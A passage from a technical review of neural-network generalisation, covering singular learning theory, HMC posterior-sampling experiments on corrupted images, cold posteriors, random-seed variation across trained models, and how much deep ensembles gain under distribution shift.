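If the perfect settings filled a region of positive volume in each phase, $v(\varepsilon)$ would level off instead of shrinking to zero. Both values of $\lambda$ would then be 0, and with enough data the odds would settle at the prior odds of the two perfect regions. The same holds if weights can take only finitely many values, as in a computer. Ege Erdil explains in the discussion under the 2023 forum post *My impression of singular learning theory*, which Erdil wrote, that there is then a gap between the best loss and the second best. The posterior mass of the second-best settings therefore shrinks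 exponentially as data accumulate, which leaves only the exact fits to compare.

A smooth prior that is positive around the best settings affects the odds only through the constant term $c$ and does not change $\lambda$. If the prior favors the complex phase by a factor of 100 and the gap in $\lambda$ is 1.5, about 22 times as much data cancels this advantage. In the example with the extra loss of 0.01, a prior factor of 150 against the simple solution would move the reversal only from about 9,100 examples to 8,550. Elliott and colleagues caution that such constants can matter a great deal when $n$ is small.

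The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much volume a region loses when an already good setting has to become slightly better. The region's overall size enters the constant instead, so a low $\lambda$ doesn't simply mean a large region. Murfet makes this point in a reply to *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a 2023 forum post by Joar Skalse.

### What λ leaves out

The training distribution determines $\lambda$, because it determines which weight changes raise the loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that in a regular model, where each setting of the weights gives different predictions and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights regardless of the data. In a neural network, $\lambda$ can be smaller and vary with the data. A weight attached to a pixel that is always black in training adds nothing to $\lambda$,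 even if it has a large effect on a noisy test image.

Wang and Murfet measured this dependence in small transformers that classify strings of brackets. In their training data, checking that the brackets nest properly gives the same answers as checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They added strings that would nest properly except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them substantially raised the estimated $\lambda$ of networks that check nesting and hardly changed that of networks that count. The added strings can change the odds between the two solutions because they rule out more approximate versions of the nesting rule than of the counting rule. Under the exact-fit rule, the odds would stay the same because both solutions classify these strings identically.

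Designing strings to produce this effect was not easy. A second set, meant to raise $\lambda$ for the counting networks, instead lowered it for all the networks. It fell most for those that check nesting, so the gap between the two groups still moved in the intended direction.

A phase can also contain settings that behave differently off-distribution. In the two-feature linear model, all the perfect fits lie on one line with the same $\lambda$, yet they disagree on $(1,-1)$. Skalse's post has a larger example, a polynomial with 15 weights:

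$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

The only training point is $(1,1)$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, but at $x=2$ they give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$, because more directions in weight space leave that function unchanged, and that the theory therefore favors a needlessly complicated answer. With squared error and this single point, however, $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ at every perfect fit, because the data impose only one condition, $f(1)=1$, and the other 14 directions are free. The five functions belong to one connected phase, so the theory does not rank them against each other, and their relative posterior mass depends on the prior.

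Skalse's broader point doesn't depend on the example. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures simplicity relative to a particular way of encoding functions in weights, and some encodings give a function that looks complicated a lower $\lambda$ than one that looks simple. Murfet agrees that this is possible. Skalse says that low $\lambda$ and ordinary simplicity probably go together in real neural networks, and Murfet says that the two notions are related, but Watanabe's theorems do not establish that they go together.

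### Choosing between weights that do the same thing

Another objection is that the weights ranked in textbook examples of the theory often behave identically. In the discussion under Erdil's post, a commenter proposes the model $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$, where the correct output is always zero. Its loss is $\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, the same function as Levine's $a^2b^2$. Every setting on either axis has zero loss, and the theory ranks the point where the axes cross highest. But all of these settings compute the same function, so the commenter concedes that the choice between them may not matter. Erdil asks why predicting how a network generalizes would require knowing which of these weights is more likely.

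One reply is that training usually stops slightly short of a perfect setting. The function has slope 0.1 at $(0.1,1)$, which is near the axis but far from the crossing, and slope 0.01 at $(0.1,0.1)$, which is near the crossing. Erdil accepts that there are more nearly optimal settings around the crossing, but doubts that this adds a useful prediction to the older idea that simple functions occupy more of weight space.

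The example also illustrates the theory's main quantity, $\lambda$, poorly, because all points on the axes have $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and the crossing differs only in its multiplicity. The crossing's advantage grows in proportion to $\log n$, which only doubles between a thousand and a million examples.

The commenter suggests that a better example would have several settings that fit the training data perfectly but compute different functions outside it. The bracket task has such settings, so the objection applies to the textbook example but not to every use of the ranking.

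### How much data the formula needs

Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, but a reversal between two phases happens at a particular finite $n$. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says the unknown smaller terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy models.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes realistic networks. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that its formula is accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. The formula also depends on exact features of the loss that a tiny change can remove. For example, $K(w)=w^4$ has $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Adding $0.001\,w^2$ changes $\lambda$ to $\tfrac12$, but the added term dominates only where $K$ is below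 about one millionth, so the posterior behaves much as if $\lambda$ were $\tfrac14$ up to roughly a million examples.

Vaintrob's main example is a network that represents a matrix as the product of two others. The theory gives a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. But in the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values decline gradually, with no gap between the large and the negligible ones. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

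In the exchange with Skalse, Murfet argues that only experiments can show whether the formula works at a given $n$. It has worked better than expected in small models where researchers can sample the posterior, but Murfet leaves open whether it gives useful insight for large language models and the amounts of data used to train them.

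## Posterior sampling experiments on shifted inputs

In the most careful posterior sampling experiments, the Bayesian average beat a single trained network on ordinary images but often lost to it on altered ones.

### Drawing networks from the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weight setting as a particle sliding over a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. The sampler pushes the particle in a random direction and follows its motion through thousands of small steps, computing each gradient from the whole training set. It then keeps the new position or returns to the old one, using a random rule that corrects for the error of moving in finite steps. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that these long, directed paths explore high-dimensional spaces much better than a random walk. Given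 unlimited time, the settings that HMC visits follow the posterior exactly. Methods that need less computation usually lack this guarantee, because they assume a simple shape for the posterior or use small batches of data, whose noise distorts the result.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of objects in ten classes. Each sample took 70,000 steps and about an hour on 512 specialised processors. The team ran three chains, separate runs from different random starts, and kept 240 networks from each. The whole computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for the ordinary network.

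They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the test images at five intensities. The table gives the accuracy of several methods, with results on corrupted images averaged over 16 corruptions and all intensities. It also gives the share of corrupted images on which each method chose the same class as HMC.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Agreement with HMC on corrupted images |
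|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HMC average | 89.6% | 70.9% | – |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight. SGLD samples by adding noise to small-batch gradient steps, and cyclical SGHMC adds momentum and a step size that repeatedly rises and falls. Cyclical SGHMC matched HMC's predictions more often than SGLD did, but it was less accurate on corrupted images.

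The HMC average scored six points higher than the single network on ordinary images but no higher on corrupted ones. On some types of corruption it did much worse. Izmailov and colleagues report that under the strongest pixelation, the HMC average scored 44% and the MAP solution 69%, although the objects were still recognizable.

The average's confidence was still somewhat useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used it to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The average scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the deep ensemble's 0.85. But low confidence doesn't help much if the task is to classify the image correctly.

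### Digits and house numbers

In their follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues used smaller networks and ran one chain of 100 samples for each, discarding the first ten and averaging the rest. A fully connected network trained on MNIST digits scored 98.2% on clean digits with HMC and 98.5% with MAP training. With strong Gaussian noise added, it scored 43.2% with HMC and 70.6% with MAP, and under the brightness corruption it scored 22.3% with HMC and 50.6% with MAP. The two methods scored about the same under the stripe corruption.

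The team also tested the MNIST networks on cropped, grayscale photographs of house numbers. The convolutional network's Bayesian average was nearly 20 points less accurate than its MAP solution, while the fully connected network was about equally accurate with either. However, on STL-10, a set of photographs with mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-10 network's Bayesian average was more accurate than its MAP solution.

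### How corruption activates unused weights

Much of the failure on noisy digits comes from the weights on always-black pixels, which Lemma 1 leaves random in every sampled network. When noise reaches those pixels, the disturbance can be large. In the fully connected network, the prior standard deviation of each weight was 0.1. Suppose that 100 border pixels receive independent noise with standard deviation 3. Each neuron in the first layer then receives an extra random input with standard deviation

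$$0.1\times 3\times\sqrt{100}=3$$

The MAP solution has weights near zero on those pixels, so it receives almost none of this extra input.

Averaging does not reliably cancel the disturbance, because the later layers are nonlinear and each network may already fail to recognize the digit. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that under noise of this strength a single HMC sample classified only about 20% of digits correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a bright enough value at a formerly black pixel determines a sampled network's answer regardless of the rest of the image, so a vote among such networks contains no information about the digit.

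To test the extension of Lemma 1 to combinations of pixels, the team added noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least. This noise greatly worsened the Bayesian average's performance but hardly affected the MAP solution. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

Very small training sets should cause a similar problem on ordinary test images, because more combinations of pixels happen to be constant in a small sample. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average scored 53.4%, below the MAP solution's 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they scored 90.3% and 90.2%.

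### Why cruder approximations do better

A deep ensemble avoids this problem because it averages MAP solutions, whose unused weights are near zero. Two other methods also stay close to an SGD solution. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from late training steps, and Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units in a trained network.

Mean-field variational inference avoids the problem for a different reason. Suppose the two-feature linear model is trained on 99 examples with $x_1=x_2=1$, now with output noise of variance 1. The data determine $w_1+w_2$ quite precisely but don't constrain $w_1-w_2$, whose exact posterior variance remains 2. A mean-field approximation treats the two weights as independent, so their sum and difference must have the same variance. The best fit gives each weight a variance of 0.01, and the difference a variance of only 0.02. On the input $(1,-1)$, the model's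 prediction is $w_1-w_2$, which therefore varies far less than under the exact posterior. The approximation doesn't reduce the variance of a single black pixel's weight in this way, because that weight is independent of the others in the exact posterior too.

Good results from approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence for the exact Bayesian average. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that these results may even indicate poor approximation. A later comparison, *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024), is consistent with this. Its new sampler made predictions similar to HMC's on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and also lost accuracy sharply as corruption grew stronger.

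### What priors based on the data repaired

EmpCov, the prior that narrows first-layer weights along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, recovered part of the lost accuracy. In a convolutional MNIST network, Izmailov and colleagues found that it raised the Bayesian model average's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, it brought the average roughly level with deep ensembles, although the average was still less accurate than the MAP solution when the contrast changed. Other standard priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem.

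EmpCov helped with the kind of shift it was designed for, but it did little for the convolutional network under fog or brightness corruptions. These corruptions raise the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. A large negative shift can make a ReLU unit output zero everywhere in the image. The team therefore designed a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero. This prior greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

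*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on the test inputs as well as the training inputs. The model can then become less certain when a new input looks unlike the training data. The paper uses variational inference, so it does not test what an accurately sampled posterior would do.

### Whether the chains missed something

An HMC chain can stay in one part of weight space and never reach another that holds most of the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared their three chains and found that the distributions of some weights clearly differed between them. The predictions matched better. A standard measure of disagreement between chains was low for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images.

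That check used ordinary images. One chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 94% of ordinary images but only 86% of corrupted ones, which matter most here. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls the ResNet run the largest HMC experiment on a Bayesian neural network and notes that later work has questioned whether its chains fully explore the posterior. However, *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combined HMC runs from ten random starts in one example and found no considerable improvement over a single run.

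The smaller experiments used only one short chain, but more samples changed little. Izmailov and colleagues measured 22.3% accuracy under the brightness corruption with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. A better sampler could change these accuracies, but it could not remove the dead-pixel problem, because Lemma 1 holds for the entire posterior and the unused weights are random throughout it.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or noisy ones, might remove this problem. If the training images included noise at the border, the weights on those pixels would affect the likelihood and would no longer keep their prior distribution. Neither HMC study used augmentation. Random alterations make the likelihood hard to define and would also disturb the sampler. The comparison was fair, since the SGD networks had no augmentation either, but it leaves out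 a standard part of practical training.

### Cold posteriors

Many Bayesian deep learning experiments change the posterior before sampling from it, by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

The true posterior has temperature $T = 1$. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around the most probable settings. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that cold posteriors predict better than the true posterior, and called this the cold posterior effect.

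Cooling should help with dead pixels because it narrows the prior as well as sharpening the likelihood. A Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$ becomes one with variance $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.01$, the unused weights in the example above have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the extra input to each neuron falls from 3 to 0.3. Sharpening only the likelihood, as some studies do, would leave the standard deviation of these weights at 0.1.

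Experiments partly support this. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that HMC at $T=0.001$ was about as robust to Gaussian noise on MNIST as SGD. But Izmailov and colleagues found that, across the full set of MNIST corruptions, $T=0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with brightness and stripes, and made little difference on average.

Researchers disagree about why cooling helps on ordinary test data. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with data augmentation but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without augmentation. They concluded that the benefit of cooling is largely an artifact of augmentation. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) supports part of this account, arguing that sharpening the likelihood compensates for the error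 that augmentation introduces. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built augmentation into the model with a valid likelihood and still found the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, 2021) reports that selective labelling of the data or a bad prior can also produce it. According to the review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), nobody has fully explained the effect.

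*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that cooling can also compensate for a poor approximation. In the two-feature example, the mean-field fit has about twice the correct variance on the familiar input $(1,1)$, so a temperature of about ½ corrects it. The same cooling also halves the variance on $(1,-1)$, which was already far too small.

For an agent, cooling can also change how much weight each rule gets. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors performed better in Bayesian Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, on a set of small video games. Suppose the coin rule and the rightward rule fill regions of equal volume, each with uniform density, and the posterior splits 60/40 between them. At $T=0.1$, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the split becomes 98/2, so the agent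 behaves almost as if it had learned a single rule.

### Newer samplers

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed for sampling. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) first run variational inference to find weights that contribute little to the uncertainty of the predictions, then use this information to speed up full-batch HMC. Their method could be risky on shifted inputs, because weights on dead pixels contribute nothing to the uncertainty on ordinary images. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) runs many short chains in parallel and reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) tried to move a population of networks gradually from the prior to the posterior, but one network ended up with nearly all the population's weight. Its final method instead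 samples from a flattened version of the posterior.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, scale sampling to networks with 10 to 22 million weights, including a small language model. Their sampler starts from trained networks and uses the noise in small-batch gradients to explore around them. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it reached 91.4% accuracy with a larger ResNet, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. To handle networks this large, it replaces HMC's exact accept-or-reject rule with a safeguard that takes less computation, and the authors acknowledge that some bias remains. The method makes sampling more practical, but the results do not show whether a more exact posterior would do better on corrupted images.

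### Better predictions from the same samples

The HMC results show that a faithful Bayesian average can do worse than one trained network, but not that averaging caused the failure, since the individual samples were already fragile. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, tested this by reusing the ResNet-20 samples with their weights unchanged. They confirmed that the plain HMC average was worse than a deep ensemble at every level of corruption, then adjusted each layer's activity so that its mean and its correlations across the image matched those from training.

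This adjustment raised accuracy by 24.6 points for HMC and 12.4 for the ensemble, after which the two performed about equally. The sampled networks had therefore kept the information needed to classify corrupted images. However, the method has an advantage over the plain average because it uses extra information: it needs a batch of test images with the same corruption to measure how their statistics have changed.

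Averaging can also help when a misleading cue disappears. Izmailov and colleagues used a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the correct label during training but not at test time, so two different rules fit the training data, as in the coin example. A convolutional network's Bayesian average scored 64.3% on the test digits, compared with 48.6% for its MAP solution. The EmpCov prior made almost no difference for that network, and in a fully connected network it lowered the average's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The added pixels varied a great deal in training, so a prior that allows larger weights along high-variance directions also allows larger weights on the misleading cue.

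## Retraining experiments: how far separate runs disagree and what averaging them gains

Accurate posterior sampling takes too much computation for most networks, but anyone who can train a network once can usually train it again with a different random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing it often makes a large difference to how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, so the data and the training method don't fully determine that behavior.

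### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. They did this 100 times from the same copy of BERT, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

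On ordinary test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. A model using it will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

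A network can fail on new data because relying on a misleading cue helps it fit the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every network that fits such data well should make the same mistake. If different cues fit the training data equally well, networks with equal test scores should make different mistakes. To distinguish these two cases, the team changed only arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, and ran stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one behavior. The results varied between runs in every area they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

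### Two clusters of runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the models that McCoy and colleagues had released and examined where they lie in weight space. For two trained networks with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they computed the loss along the straight line between them:

$$w_\alpha=\alpha\,w_A+(1-\alpha)\,w_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

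The two networks lie in the same basin if the loss stays low all the way between them, while a rise in the loss along the way means a barrier separates them. The team compared the five models that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut with the five that relied on it most. Models within each group were well connected, but barriers tended to separate the two groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary sentence pairs, so finding them did not require HANS.

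Sorting all the models by the barriers between them produced two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, though they could still pick up shortcuts based on that structure. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS score much better than sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a solution.

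Longer training would not have merged the clusters. Juneja and colleagues tracked runs as they trained on a second task, recognizing paraphrased questions. Some runs near the boundary between the clusters drifted toward the larger one, but those near the center of either cluster became more firmly settled in it.

The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, so the two strategies did not fit the task equally well. A barrier alone does not prove that two networks behave differently, because renumbering a network's hidden neurons rearranges its weights without changing what it computes. The evidence that these clusters use different strategies comes from their HANS scores.

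### Language models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning runs start with almost all the same weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) instead varied the seed of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

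The individual answers matched less well. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Small models get many such questions wrong, so part of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

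Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of these runs at each size gave to the next word or word fragment. The models began alike because they all gave every word about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each word is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest mostly did not and ended about as far apart as they had begun.

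The loss fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart. Suppose, for example, that the next word is A or B with probability 0.4 each, and C or D with probability 0.1 each. Two untrained models both give every word 0.25. Later, one gives A 0.55 and B 0.25, the other does the reverse, and both give C and D 0.1 each. Both models are now closer to the true probabilities, but they no longer agree.

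The models diverged most on rare words. By the end of training, they disagreed about these words more than they had at the start, even though their loss on them had fallen. The data contain few examples of each rare word, so the seed has more influence on what the models learn about it.

McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if pretraining were repeated too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same safety training. The models' patterns of refusal correlated at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run but only at 0.811 between separate pretraining runs on the same data.

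### Why averaging lowers the loss

A deep ensemble makes use of this disagreement by averaging the probabilities that $M$ networks, trained with different seeds, give to each possible output:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

The average is over predictions rather than weights, because averaging the weights of two networks from different loss basins can produce a network on the barrier between them, which may perform worse than either.

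If member $m$ gives probability $p_m$ to the correct output, its loss is $-\log p_m$. This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\Big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(-\log p_m\big)$$

Suppose one member gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The ensemble gives it 0.5, so its loss is 0.69, which is better than the average from choosing a member at random but worse than choosing the first one.

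The inequality holds for any set of networks and any input, including inputs unlike the training data. It therefore applies to posterior samples, so a Bayesian model average cannot have a higher loss than the average loss of its samples. The model average can still have a higher loss than the MAP solution, which need not resemble those samples.

Averaging gives no such guarantee for accuracy. In a two-class problem, if three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 to the correct class, two of them are right, but the average of all three is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong.

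For the Brier score, another common loss, the size of the gain has an exact formula. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as $y_k=1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, use the fact that the ensemble's improvement over its average member equals the variance of the members' predictions:

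$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m,k}\big(p_m(k)-y_k\big)^2-\sum_k\big(p_{\text{ens}}(k)-y_k\big)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m,k}\big(p_m(k)-p_{\text{ens}}(k)\big)^2$$

The right-hand side does not include the correct answer, so anyone can calculate the gain from averaging on a new input without knowing that answer. Calculating the remaining error does require it. If all the members make the same prediction, the gain is zero.

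### Gains on shifted data

Averaging should help more on unfamiliar inputs, because ensemble members usually disagree more there. McAfee and Barnes tested this with 100 networks that forecast El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate simulations. They trained the networks on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 and tested them on years up to 2098 under a warming scenario. The forecasts grew worse during the 21st century, and from about 2040 the networks also disagreed more. The ensemble's loss rose more slowly than its average member's. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the individual networks became slightly more confident as they became less accurate, so a single network's confidence would not have revealed the decline.

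On familiar years, performance stopped improving once the ensemble had roughly 10 to 20 members. In forecasts for the next few months, the ensemble chose the right category more often than its best member, but its loss was no better because averaging well-calibrated predictions had made them underconfident. Rescaling the ensemble's probabilities largely corrected this.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared one network with a deep ensemble on the image classification dataset CIFAR-10 and on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy.

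| Images and method | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, one network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary, deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 |
| Corrupted, one network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 |
| Corrupted, deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 |

On corrupted images, averaging reduced the loss by about a third but raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. The ensemble's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network, was about as accurate as the ensemble, at 57.8%, but had a higher loss of 2.054.

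In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) studied shifts that arise in real laboratories, unlike the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Their networks classify each four-second window of electrical recordings from rodents as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The team trained the networks on ordinary mice from one source and tested them on five other groups, which differed in laboratory, genetic makeup or species. They compared the MAP solution with nine approximate Bayesian methods, using two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. The table gives the macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts each sleep stage equally, for some of these methods.

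| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAP solution | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

SWAG and SGLD start from one trained network and explore the weights around it. The deep ensemble averages ten separate runs, and MultiSWAG averages ten runs with SWAG's local variation added to each. On shifted data, the deep ensemble gained about 6 points with U-Sleep but fewer than 3 with CNN-GRU, and its predicted probabilities were the best of any method for both designs. Rescaling the single network's confidence helped little.

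Spindle, an older sleep classifier that models how sleep stages follow one another, scored 79.6 on the shifted groups without averaging, about the same as the CNN-GRU ensemble, but its probabilities were much less reliable. The five groups contain only 50 day-long recordings, and most of them differ from one another in several ways at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of laboratory, genes and species. None of the nine methods samples the posterior as faithfully as HMC, so the gains from averaging do not conflict with the losses seen in the HMC experiments on corrupted images.

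### When the members agree and are wrong

When separate runs don't disagree, averaging them gains nothing, and they may all be wrong. If all ten runs of the CoinRun agent learned to move right, their ensemble would move right with near certainty and walk past the coin.

All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models gave the wrong label to the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test pairs. If each model had made independent mistakes on 16% of the pairs, there would almost certainly be no pair that all 100 got wrong. Some of the 526 are arguably mislabeled in the dataset, but others require counting or knowledge of the world. The models also shared errors on some of the HANS pairs. Nearly all of them concluded from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators had helped the managers. No model scored above 4% on pairs of this kind, so an ensemble of all 100 would be confidently wrong about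 them.

Networks from the same basin are more likely to make the same mistakes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often two networks give the same wrong answer to ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. For one type of network, the rate was 19.7% within a basin and 10.5% between networks from different starting weights. An ensemble of networks from different starting weights was also more accurate (78.2%) than an ensemble from a single basin (72.2%).

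Some ensemble methods, such as BatchEnsemble, make agreement likely by design. To save memory, BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members hardly disagreed even on badly corrupted images, where the ensemble's accuracy was 54.7%, no better than a single network's.

Even a proper deep ensemble can fail to detect a change in its inputs. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars with sloping backs. They measured how well disagreement between the networks distinguished those cars from other body styles, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.88 for estate cars but only 0.56 for notchbacks, which look more like the training cars. The ensemble's pressure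 error was 35% higher on estate cars than on cars with sloping backs, but its disagreement about pressure was only 11% higher. Multiplying the estimated uncertainty by a constant cannot correct this mismatch, because it would raise the estimates for both kinds of car in the same proportion.

### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

When training penalizes large weights, each ensemble member ends at or near a local peak of the posterior density. A large network's posterior has many such peaks, so Wilson and Izmailov count the ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average. They argue that most of the benefit comes from averaging across basins, and the sleep results fit this view. On shifted data, the deep ensemble outscored SWAG and SGLD, and adding local variation to the ensemble did not consistently help.

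McAfee and Barnes, citing work by D'Angelo and Fortuin and by Wild and colleagues, explain that even an infinite ensemble does not converge to the posterior, because its members stay at the posterior's peaks. The two-feature linear model with weight decay is an extreme case, because all its runs end at the same point.

An ensemble can also weight basins incorrectly. As it grows, each basin's share approaches the probability that a training run ends there. In the earlier example, the coin rule holds 60% of the posterior because its region is larger, although the rightward rule has four times the density. If half of all runs reach each region, the ensemble splits 50/50 between the coin and rightward rules. Weighting each member by its posterior density would change the split to 20/80, even further from the correct 60/40, because density ignores volume. The correct weights depend on each basin's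 free energy, which ordinary training does not calculate.

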